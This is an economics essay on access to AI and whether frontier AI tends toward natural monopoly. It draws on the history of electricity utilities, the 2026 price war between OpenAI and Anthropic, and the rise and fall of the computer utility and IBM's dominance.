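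Japan and South Korea are the best evidence that more people use AI when models handle their language better. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Japanese in 2023. GPT-4o scored 89 and 80. Since the first half of 2025 the share of people using AI has risen by 34 per cent in Japan and 43 per cent in South Korea, where use surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model much better at Korean. Both countries already had excellent connections and high incomes, so language may have been one of the few barriers left. But the newer models were also better in general, and both governments were promoting AI, so the effect of language cannot be separated from these other causes.

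Some people cannot buy some AI services at any price. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer theirs in China, Russia or Iran. DeepSeek's chatbot, which is free and requires no bank card, has filled part of this gap. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* reports that its use rose rapidly during 2025, especially in countries that American services do not reach and in parts of Africa. Microsoft has poor data for several of these countries, so their true level of AI use could be well above its estimate.

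Payment methods are another obstacle. Most AI subscriptions work like monthly phone contracts, with a regular charge to a bank card, and few people in low-income countries have a card that works for foreign purchases. OpenAI moved partway towards the prepaid model in India by accepting payments through UPI, the national instant-payment system.

### What a free account gives

Users of free plans benefit from cheaper inference through more answers or better models. Suppose a company spends 10 cents a month on each free user. If an answer costs 2 cents, the user gets five answers a month. After a 13-fold fall in cost, the same budget buys 65 answers, or fewer answers from a better model. This is probably the main way that falling costs have widened access for ordinary people, who don't pay per token.

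AI companies still decide what free users get. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, while subscribers had much higher limits. A student with a few homework questions might never notice, but somebody who wanted an agent to rebuild a small shop's accounts would. Free and paid plans therefore now differ less in the quality of a single answer and more in how much work the user can hand over.

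OpenAI sells a cheaper plan, Go, between the two. FeedBagel's *ChatGPT adoption deepens and widens globally, OpenAI Signals data shows* reports that Go expanded worldwide at $8 a month and that a trial of advertising to support free access began in the United States. A subscription takes a much larger share of some people's incomes than of others'.

| Plan | Share of income at $80,000 a year | Share of income at $1,200 a year |
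|---|---|---|
| Free | 0% | 0% |
| $8 a month | 0.12% | 8% |
| $20 a month | 0.3% | 20% |

Companies can charge less in poorer countries, as OpenAI did in India, where Go went on sale at 399 rupees (under $5) a month. But each answer costs money to generate, so a company loses money on any subscriber who costs more to serve than the local price. Advertising has a similar limit, since advertisers pay more to reach people with more to spend, so an advert seen in Malawi will fund fewer answers than one seen in Canada. Developers also restrict a few of their strongest models to approved organisations, so other users cannot get access to them at any price.

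### Public measures for AI

Governments have mostly tried to widen access to AI through schools, public services and training. South Korea rose from 25th to 18th in Microsoft's ranking in the second half of 2025. Microsoft attributes the rise to government policies, better Korean in the leading models and popular consumer features, but does not separate their effects. In September 2025, Estonia started a programme to give about 20,000 secondary-school students AI tools and train their teachers, addressing both price and skill. Both countries already had nearly universal internet access.

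The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* names weak electricity, connectivity, skills, management and institutions as the main constraints in developing economies. It advises governments to improve these and to adapt "small AI" (cheap systems for particular tasks) to local languages instead of building frontier models. A small model that runs on a phone needs less data and can work over a poor connection, which makes it useful to a farmer or a nurse without a fast network, though it is less capable than the best models.

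The REA's method of lending for the fixed cost of a connection applies only partly to the least developed countries. American farmers could generally pay their monthly bills, so they needed credit more than a lasting subsidy. In the least developed countries, 3G already covers many of the people who are offline, and a data plan alone costs 6.1 per cent of the average income. Lending for more masts would do little for people who have coverage but cannot afford to use it. Cheaper data, subsidised smartphones or a free service that uses very little data would help them more.

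## Why cheap output can come from a few producers

An American farm that got a power line in the 1930s usually had one supplier, the company or cooperative that owned the line. Electricity became cheaper in most of the next thirty years, but hardly any household could choose its supplier.

### One network or two

A business has economies of scale when its average cost falls as its output rises. Suppose a town's electricity network costs $10 million a year, and serving each customer costs another $100. With 50,000 customers, a single company spends $15 million, or $300 a customer. If two companies each build a network and serve half the customers, each spends $12.5 million, or $500 a customer.

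Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition, where C is the cost of producing a given quantity:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

One firm can make the whole quantity for less than two firms that split it.

Competition in such a town tends not to last. Once both networks exist, each company gains from any customer who pays more than $100, so they may cut their prices almost to that level. At that price, neither recovers the cost of its network. One goes bankrupt or sells out, and the survivor can charge far more than $300. A government can avoid both the duplicate network and the overcharging by licensing one company and capping its price at the average cost.

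A high fixed cost does not guarantee a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a ping pong ball factory, which is expensive to build and cheap to run. When the factory is full and customers want more balls, a new firm may be able to build the second factory as cheaply as the owner of the first. Whether a natural monopoly exists depends on how much the market buys compared with the output at which a firm's average cost stops falling.

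Even electricity's status as a natural monopoly is disputed. Walter Primeaux found in 1975 that public utilities in cities with two competing electric companies had average costs about 11 per cent lower than those of similar monopolies, apparently because competition made them less wasteful. McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, argues that scholars have defined natural monopoly so strictly that it is "possible to describe in theory but non-existent in the real world", and proposes a five-part test for deciding which services to regulate.

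### Insull's Chicago

Samuel Insull took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892, when it was one of many small electricity companies in the city. He bought up its rivals, and by 1907 the merged company, Commonwealth Edison, served nearly all of Chicago.

Larger machines made each unit of capacity cheaper. Engineers' rule of thumb is that a plant with twice the capacity costs only about 50% more to build, which cuts the cost per kilowatt by about a quarter. (Grosch's law was a similar rule for early computers.) In 1903 Insull's company opened a station with a 5,000-kilowatt steam turbine, far larger than any its maker, General Electric, had built before. In 1929 a 208,000-kilowatt unit started up at a station his companies had built just outside the city.

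A large turbine saves money only if customers keep it busy. Suppose a 10,000-kilowatt station costs $200,000 a year in interest and depreciation. If it runs at full power for the four hours each evening when people light their homes, it produces 14.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, and that cost comes to 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If streetcars and factories also use its full output for eight hours during the day, the cost falls to 0.5 cents. Insull therefore charged less per kilowatt-hour to customers who used their connection for more hours.

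In 1898 Insull also told the industry's trade association that states should set electricity prices and in return protect companies from competitors. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions such powers over electric companies in 1907, and most states had followed by 1920.

Regulation may have helped electric companies more than their customers. George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared regulated and unregulated states in 1962 and found little effect on prices, although later economists disputed how to interpret their results. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that prices and profits rose in the states that regulated first, relative to other states. If they were right, most of the fall in price before 1930 came from bigger turbines and fuller use of them, and little from regulation.

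### Holding companies and the 1935 Act

During the 1920s, holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, bought local utilities across the country. By 1932 the eight largest holding companies controlled 73 per cent of the investor-owned electricity industry.

Holding companies let people control a utility with little money of their own. Suppose a utility with $100 million of plant raised half of that from bonds, a quarter from non-voting shares and a quarter from voting shares. A holding company could control it by buying just over half of the voting shares, for about $12.5 million. If the holding company raised that money in the same proportions, a second holding company could control the first for about $1.6 million. If the second did the same, someone could control it, and therefore the utility, for about $200,000.

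Interest on the bonds at each level came out of the same utility's earnings, so a modest fall in those earnings could wipe out the companies at the top. Insull's pyramid collapsed in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. State commissions could do little about the holding companies, which operated across state lines. A holding company could charge its utilities high fees for engineering and management, and a commission might then allow those fees as a cost when it set the local price.

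The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and, with some exceptions, to shrink to a single connected system. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

The real price of electricity to households fell between 1902 and 1930, while ownership was becoming concentrated. It fell by about the same proportion between 1930 and 1970, mostly after the Act had dispersed ownership. The Act changed who owned the utilities but hardly affected a household's choice of supplier, since a typical town had only one before and after it.

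### How many firms a market can support

Most markets fall between a natural monopoly and a crowd of small sellers. A simple model gives the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, on a product, so that the price is S divided by the total quantity, Q. Each firm pays c for every unit it makes and decides how much to produce. If a firm making q units adds one more, it gains the price, S/Q, but the extra output lowers the price of everything it already sells, which costs it Sq/Q². It stops expanding when the net gain equals the cost of the unit:

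S/Q − Sq/Q² = c

If N firms are equal, each makes Q/N. Writing p for the price, the condition becomes

p × (1 − 1/N) = c

Each firm therefore keeps 1/N of its revenue after paying for the units it sold. Its revenue is S/N, so it keeps S/N². A new firm will enter as long as that sum exceeds the fixed cost, F, of being in the business, so entry stops when S/N² = F, or

N = √(S/F)

| Total spending, S | Fixed cost, F | Number of firms, N | Price |
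|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.11 × c |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.01 × c |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.11 × c |

The formula for N does not include the unit cost, c. If running a model becomes 13 times cheaper and customers spend the same total, the price also falls 13-fold, and the market still has ten firms with the same margins. Cheaper production supports more firms only if customers spend more in total, and supporting twice as many firms takes four times the spending.

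In the last row of the table, the market is a hundred times larger but has no more firms, because the fixed cost grew with it. John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries the fixed cost is whatever the technology requires, such as the cost of one efficient salt works. In others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make their product more attractive. A larger market makes this spending more rewarding, so firms spend more, and a newcomer has to match them. Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs, because competition determines them and a firm cannot get the money back if it leaves.

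Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated in industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but in heavily advertised industries, such as soft drinks, a few firms held a large share however big the market was.

The argument holds only if customers agree on what is better and are willing to pay for it. If many are content with a basic product, a small firm can serve them without spending as much as the leaders.

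The number of firms that can survive also depends on how fiercely they compete on price. The model assumes that firms choose quantities, which leaves them a margin. If they instead competed on price, selling identical products to customers who always bought the cheapest, two firms would be enough to push the price down to c. Neither could then recover its fixed cost, and only one could last. Sutton concluded more generally that fiercer price competition leaves room for fewer firms.

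### The fixed cost of a frontier model

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of an AI model into pre-training, which produces a general model from a very large body of text; fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular uses; and running it. Pre-training and fine-tuning are fixed costs, and pre-training is by far the larger. They cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models grew 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. Because chips got cheaper, spending on that computing grew more slowly, at 3.09-fold a year. They note that if this growth continued, a model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, but they expect it to slow as training takes up more of the economy.

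Estimates for a single model vary widely. Korinek and Vipra give $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, while Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier version of their study, gives $650 million for Gemini. In the formula above, a fivefold difference in F changes the number of firms by a factor of 2.2.

Developers choose how much to spend on training, much as the soft drink makers Sutton studied chose how much to spend on advertising. A company could train a model as good as last year's for much less, but it would lose the customers who want the best model.

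A rough calculation suggests that the cost of training a leading model has grown about as fast as the market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. Anthropic alone took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which is $68 billion a year, or 23 times the 2023 market. If training costs kept growing 3.09-fold a year, they rose about 30-fold over the same three years. Counting only Anthropic's revenue, the number of firms the market can support then fell by about an eighth. If the whole market is twice Anthropic's revenue, the number rose by about a quarter. The economic model therefore leaves room for roughly as many leading developers as in 2023, even though the market has grown more than twentyfold.

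Anthropic's accounts fit Sutton's argument less well. Under its 2025 projections, training and inference together cost about one and a half times its revenue. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that computing had fallen to 58 per cent of revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Revenue had therefore grown much faster than spending on computing, although spending may catch up again. Rijo puts the company's commitments to buy computing at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

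### Serving many users at once

Inference has its own economies of scale. To produce each new token, a chip has to read through the model's parameters, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. One pass through the parameters can serve many users at once, which is called batching. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and makes 50 passes a second. With one user, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at $16.67 per million. With 50 users, it produces nine million, at 33 cents per million. In practice, each pass takes longer as the batch grows, and the chip's memory limits how many conversations it can hold.

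The batches also have to stay full. If requests fill the chip for only eight hours a day, a million tokens cost $1. AI companies fill idle hours much as Insull did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that at night it moved chips from answering users to research and training. OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for requests that can wait up to a day, which they can process when demand is low.

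As in the ping pong factory, these savings run out once a company has enough requests to keep its machines full. After that, serving twice as many requests takes about twice as many machines. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies offering inference on the OpenRouter marketplace grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and that some models were available from more than 20 of them. Most of these companies served open-weight models that they had not paid to train. Running a model, as distinct from developing one, does not look like a natural monopoly.

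### The case for concentration

Before ChatGPT existed, Narechania (2022) argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that a machine-learning system can fit the definition of a natural monopoly because the average cost of a query keeps falling as queries accumulate. Users' queries also provide fresh, relevant training data, so the first system in a market can improve faster than its rivals. Narechania recommended that governments consider the tools they use on other natural monopolies, such as price controls.

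Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope. The same model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, so a company that has trained a model for one use can enter another for little more than the cost of fine-tuning. They add that rising training costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and they say it is unclear whether investment or expected profits will grow faster.

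Korinek and Vipra also see an early sign of a shake-out like the one that left a few firms dominant in social media. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, under a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

The argument that data advantages lead to concentration has weakened. Korinek and Vipra consider users' data a minor source of improvement, and Goldstein and Salib argue that since late 2024 progress has come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments that engineers build. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law journal article, argues that regulators' fears of monopoly are overstated and warns that acting on them early could harm competition. The case for expecting concentration therefore rests mostly on fixed costs and the chance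 that a leader's own AI will speed up its research.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small relative to the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at $1 billion, the cost of serving its users at $5 billion and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion, and conclude that fixed costs like these do not keep rivals out.

With Goldstein and Salib's numbers, the entry model has room for several firms, but not many. OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue and the $4.5 billion that Anthropic projected add up to a market of $17.5 billion, which supports about four firms if the fixed cost is $1 billion. But a developer also pays for failed experiments and general research, and Anthropic alone expected to spend $4.1 billion on training in 2025. At that fixed cost, the market supports two firms. Both estimates are too low because they leave out Google and every other seller, but doubling the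 market would only raise them to about six and three. Goldstein and Salib count three, or perhaps three and a half, companies at the frontier.

Their stronger point is that the cost of catching up keeps falling. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, so matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $12.5 million two years later. DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed the original GPT-4, cost just over $5 million to train, excluding the research behind it. They write that the railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century.

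The comparison holds for customers who are content with what models could do last year. Customers who always want the best model depend on the few companies that can afford to develop it.

### Entry, turnover and market shares

Demirer and colleagues counted 43 companies and other groups with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models, while the number of closed-model developers hardly changed. We would expect this from Sutton's argument, since entry is easy where the fixed cost is low.

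The top model usually held its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in 2025. But the lead moved within a small group of companies. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, found that Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek handled 87.1 per cent of tokens between August 2025 and February 2026. By late November 2026 a single DeepSeek model processed 40 per cent, which alone adds nearly 1,600 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

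Revenue is more concentrated than use. Anthropic and OpenAI's share of AI start-ups' revenue rose to 89 per cent, according to a headline listed beside The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. Even if the two companies split that share equally, they would add 3,960 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for start-ups, more than twice the American threshold for high concentration. The 89 per cent figure excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, so the index for the whole market must be lower.

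Prices explain much of the difference between open-weight models' share of use and their share of revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar ability and handled under 30 per cent of tokens. If they had handled 30 per cent at a tenth of the price, they would have received about 4 per cent of the revenue. A developer can therefore win a large share of use with low prices and earn too little to pay for a frontier model.

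It is less clear how far cheap models restrain the prices of expensive ones. Lisk estimated that when a product's price changes, customers are about 15 times as likely to switch to a product in the same group, open or closed, as to one in the other group. The estimate relies on broad product categories, because the prices of individual models barely moved, and its data predate the price cuts of summer 2026.

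Differences between models also protect sellers. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in heavy demand at $3 per million input tokens, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding test. Some programmers may have preferred Claude's work, or had it built into their tools. Demirer and colleagues, who include Fradkin, later found that over half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others sent more than 90 per cent of their requests to one. Such loyalty lets several developers earn a margin, which makes a monopoly less likely. It also gives each developer some power over its own customers.

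### The price war of 2026

On 11 June 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* reported that OpenAI was considering price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make some. Woolf (2026) describes the cuts that followed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The table shows the prices of the two companies' comparable models, in dollars per million input, output and cached tokens.

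| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5 / 30 / 0.50 | |
| 24 July | | Claude Opus 5: 5 / 25 / 0.50 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4 / 20 / 0.40 | |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol: 2 / 10 / 0.20 | Claude Opus 5.5: 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol: 2 / 10 / 0.10 | |

The price of cached text matters most to programmers who use agents. Woolf estimates that cached text accounts for nearly all of their spending on tokens. OpenAI's price for it fell by 80 per cent in three months.

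Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient serving. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) also point to customers moving to cheap Chinese models. Woolf notes that without its 80 per cent price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. This is evidence that competition from open-weight models had begun to hold down the leaders' prices, at least for small models. Lisk's earlier data had given little reason to expect this effect.

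A price war can happen in a concentrated market, since it needs only two firms, and these two take most of the start-ups' revenue. A price war can also cause concentration. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, said the war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from their models (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). If margins shrink while the cost of the next model rises, fewer developers can pay for one, even though customers would see only falling prices.

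The price war shows that neither company could set its prices alone in 2026. Collusion, or a lead that customers were willing to pay for, would have kept prices up. Goldstein and Salib are therefore right that the market was competitive when they wrote, and Korinek and Vipra said the same in 2024. The two pairs disagree about whether it can stay competitive.

Profits are a better guide than prices to whether new firms will enter the market. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 per cent of its revenue, in the third. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that the company blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, so price cuts may have played only a small part. In the entry model, new firms stop arriving when existing firms only just cover their costs.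 One quarter is too short to show that frontier AI has reached that point, but the loss gives other companies little reason to enter.

Anthropic can afford such losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's filing for its stock market listing that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. That would cover operating losses at the third quarter's rate for more than fifty years, though Anthropic's computing commitments would use up the money much sooner. A long price war would therefore probably push out developers with less capital first, as rising training costs seem to have done to Inflection AI in 2024.

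## Computing: from the predicted public utility to the personal computer and the cloud

In the 1960s many experts expected a few large suppliers to dominate computing and sell it over telephone lines, as power companies sold electricity. They expected this because the best machines cost more than most customers could pay, and people now expect a few suppliers to dominate AI for much the same reason. Computing became vastly cheaper, but for the next few decades customers mostly bought their own machines.

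### The computer utility

A computer of that period could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it usually ran one job at a time while some of its parts sat idle. Time-sharing reduced this idle time by switching the machine between many people's programs so quickly that each person, typing at a terminal, seemed to have it to themselves. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the technique in November 1961, and the business people expected to grow out of it became known as the computer utility.

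In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) compared computing with electricity. Three cents kept a large light bulb burning all night or bought about 30,000 additions on a large computer. Like electricity, computing could not be stored, so a supplier had to build enough capacity for the busiest hour. Unlike a power company, a computer utility could use the existing telephone lines instead of building its own network, which weakened the case for regulating it. But Greenberger thought the programs needed to run such a service would be so expensive, and so wasteful for rivals to duplicate, that a regulated monopoly might still be the best arrangement. He weighed this against the imagination and hard work that competition encourages. He left the choice open, but expected one or two giant firms to dominate the industry if it stayed private.

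In *The Manager and the Moron* (1967), the management writer Peter Drucker was more confident about the timing. He predicted that in 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant. Most universities would plug into a shared system, and only institutions with extraordinary needs, such as MIT, would keep their own machines, as steel mills kept their own generators. Drucker called this service a public utility but didn't discuss who should regulate it. He also expected most of the money to be in the equipment and programs that used computing, because in electricity the money had never been in the power station.

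Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation research institute, was more worried about the telephone lines. Baran (1967) argued in *The Coming Computer Utility* that computing was getting cheaper so quickly that communication had become the main cost of connecting many users to one machine. Small firms could have saved money by sharing a line, but the rules allowed sharing only within a single company, which favoured large ones. Baran wanted to remove that advantage, introduce professional licensing to protect people's privacy, and let systems exchange information freely. These measures were a kind of regulation meant to keep the market open, whereas Greenberger's regulated monopoly would have closed it.

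Manley Irwin, a computer expert at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, wrote in 1966 that data centres were expected to sell computing to the public within a decade, much as power companies sold electricity. According to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*, an online history, Irwin was concerned with competition law. Under a 1956 settlement with the Justice Department, IBM, the largest computer maker, had to run its computing service as a separate business. Irwin asked whether the settlement covered selling computer time by telephone, and thought IBM might have to persuade the department that new technology had made the settlement outdated. The FCC opened an inquiry into computer services in November 1966 and decided in 1971 to leave data processing unregulated.

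Companies were as optimistic as the academics. General Electric (GE), the first computer maker to concentrate on time-sharing, projected that three quarters of all computers would support it by 1970. *Business Week* forecast that the market would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion in five years.

### Grosch's law

The main economic argument for the computer utility was a rule that Herbert Grosch proposed in the late 1940s:

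computing power = C × (cost of the machine)²

where C depends on the technology of the day. Twice the budget buys four times the power. Suppose four firms each spend $250,000 on a computer that can do one unit of work. If they pool their money, their $1 million buys a machine that can do 16 units, or four for each firm. Under Grosch's law, doubling a computer's power added about 41 per cent to its cost, a slightly larger saving than Samuel Insull got from bigger turbines.

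Selwyn's MIT doctoral study, *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (1970), examined whether the rule held in practice. Kenneth Knight had earlier compared machines introduced in the same year and found even greater economies of scale. Computing power rose in proportion to cost raised to an exponent of 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work, so twice the money would buy nearly six times the computing power for scientific work and nearly nine times for commercial work.

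The price of the machine was only part of the cost, so Selwyn analysed 1,039 computer installations run by the US government. He found that

ln X = 1.90 + 0.77 ln R

where R is the rent of the machine and X the total cost of operating it, including staff and supplies. When the rent doubled, the total cost rose by only about 70 per cent. Under Grosch's law the larger machine did four times as much work, so the cost of each computation fell by nearly 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if one counted only the rent.

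But most computers in service were small, which was odd if large machines were so much cheaper to use. So Selwyn looked at what firms bought. He adapted a method from the economist George Stigler, who reasoned that the most efficient size of plant is the one that gains market share over time. Computers changed too quickly for useful comparisons over time, so Selwyn compared industries, using data on nearly 10,000 computers in 119 branches of manufacturing.

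If large computers had no advantage, an industry whose factories were twice as large would use computers twice as powerful. If large computers did have an advantage, small factories would already have installed bigger machines than they needed, so the difference would be smaller. Selwyn found that industries with factories twice as large used computers only about a third more powerful, at 10 to 15 per cent higher rent. He concluded that firms were behaving as if there were substantial economies of scale.

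The result could also arise if computing needs grew more slowly than firm size. A factory with 2,000 workers does not need twice as many payroll programs as one with 1,000, and even the smallest available computer may have been more than a small factory needed. Selwyn assumed that computing needs grew in proportion to firm size, but could not test this with the data. Differences between industries explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in computer size.

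Grosch's law had a weakness too, because it described prices, which sellers might have set to fit it. Selwyn thought there were enough manufacturers to make this unlikely, but in 1967 IBM had 74 per cent of the computer market and its nearest rival 5 per cent, so the law largely described IBM's prices.

Selwyn did not think the evidence justified a regulated computing utility. A power station could serve a city of a million people, but nobody had shown that the best size for a computer was larger than a single customer needed. He preferred to remove the obstacles to sharing computers. Firms were reluctant to share because they wanted to control their own machines, worried about the security of their records, and would have had to rewrite their programs to switch. He suggested making shared computer centres liable for leaks of customers' data, protecting software by copyright or patent, and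 no longer making hardware buyers pay for software they did not want.

### Why sharing stopped paying

Telephone charges were a problem for time-sharing, and better computers made it worse. According to History of Computer Communications, these charges made the service unprofitable once a terminal was more than a hundred miles from the machine. Sharing saved a customer a proportion of its computing costs, so the saving in dollars shrank as those costs fell, while the telephone bill did not fall nearly as fast. The table shows the monthly costs of an imaginary firm that can halve its computing costs by sharing a large machine.

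| | At first | After computing becomes 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Its own machine | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Its share of a large machine | $5,000 | $500 |
| Telephone lines | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Saved by sharing | $3,000 | Loss of $1,500 |

The large machine is still twice as efficient in the second column, so the utility would have lost its customers even if Grosch's law had remained true. Baran (1968), in *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility*, had already reported that communications made up more than half the cost of some planned systems. Telephone networks suited conversations, but a person at a terminal sends short bursts of data with long pauses between them.

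The microprocessor then removed the large machine's advantage as well. Intel put a computer's central processor on a single chip in 1971. Designing a chip and equipping a factory to make it are expensive, but each copy costs little. If a company spends $50 million designing a processor for a large computer and sells a thousand of them, the design adds $50,000 to the cost of each. If it spends $100 million on a chip and sells ten million, the design adds $10. Economies of scale now came from making computers in large numbers, and a customer could benefit from them by buying a small one. Across different types of machine, computing power stopped rising with the square of the cost. Phillip Ein-Dor found in 1985 that Grosch's law still held among computers of the same class, but that the cheapest way to do any task was on the smallest class of machine able to do it.

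Computing had been getting cheaper for decades by then. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covered 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers, and compared their performance with that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Computers had improved on this by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure of performance, with a sharp acceleration around the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the war and average growth in computing power of 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001.

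Nordhaus measured computing power as the inverse of its cost, so growth of 55 per cent a year means that the price of a computation fell by about 35 per cent a year, the same rate that Roodman and Bye gave for computing in their comparison with AI. The price fell faster in the personal computer's first two decades. From the same data, AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or a fall of about 44 per cent a year. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost had kept falling quickly, even with cloud computing included, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

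These figures cover only calculation. Nordhaus left out the cost of software and networks, and what they added to a computer's usefulness, because there were no adequate data. The omission matters little for an adding machine, which needed only a roll of paper, but much more for the personal computer, whose owners came to depend on one company for the software.

### How IBM lost control

IBM's share of computer sales was between 69 and 80 per cent in every year from 1961 to 1967. A 74 per cent share alone adds nearly 5,500 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, three times the current American threshold for high concentration. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the market. One complaint was that IBM charged a single price for machines, programs and support, so a customer who bought programs elsewhere paid twice. That June IBM announced that it would price them separately,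 but denied any connection with the lawsuits against it. The government dropped its case in 1982.

The rivals that competed directly with IBM did badly. GE considered a plan to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360 line, which would have cost $450 million to $500 million over six or seven years before production. In May 1970 it sold nearly all its computer business to Honeywell. The electronics company RCA launched a new range in September 1970, and within a week IBM announced a cheaper machine with more memory. RCA left the business the next year. This fits John Sutton's argument from the previous section that the leader's spending determines how much rivals must spend to stay in the market. Even GE and RCA, two of America's largest industrial companies, decided not to spend that much.

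In a 1999 study of the computer industry, Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein explained IBM's long dominance and its end in terms of competition between platforms. A platform is a set of standard components, such as a processor, an operating system and the programs written for it, around which buyers and sellers organise their work. Customers could run their System/360 programs on newer IBM machines, but would have had to rewrite them for a competitor's. Even a very good new platform had trouble winning these customers because it had few programs, and programmers had little reason to write for a platform with few customers.

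New platforms therefore grew up among customers that IBM was not serving well, which Bresnahan and Greenstein called indirect entry. Ninety-one new companies introduced minicomputers between 1968 and 1972. Many of their customers were scientists and engineers who could write their own programs and did not need IBM's sales staff. Personal computers began in the mid-1970s as kits for hobbyists. Neither minicomputers nor personal computers threatened IBM's business at first. But each platform gained its own programs and customers, and by the 1990s networks of small computers were taking over work that companies had once done on IBM's large machines, known as mainframes.

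IBM joined the personal computer market in August 1981 and quickly set its standard. To move fast, it had bought the main parts from other companies. Intel supplied the processor, and Microsoft supplied the operating system but kept the right to sell it to others. Bresnahan and Greenstein used the term "divided technical leadership" for arrangements like this, in which different firms control essential parts of the same platform and any of them may try to take over the rest. Compaq and other manufacturers soon sold machines that ran the same programs. In 1986 Compaq released a computer with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did. The next year IBM changed its design so that others could not copy it freely, but most manufacturers and customers kept the old one.

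*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) argues that IBM's trouble in personal computers came from assets that two businesses in the same firm have to share, such as its reputation. If mainframe customers value reliability above all and personal computer buyers want the latest parts at once, a rushed product can harm the mainframe business and a careful one arrives too late. The firm's managers then fight over how to use the reputation. IBM had set up the personal computer unit separately but later brought it back under the main organisation, where conflicts with the mainframe divisions led to mistakes, and IBM lost control of the standard as a result. The paper rejects the popular explanation that IBM was too slow and complacent to understand small computers. IBM's personal computer business reached $4 billion, enough to have made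 it the third largest computer company in the world on its own.

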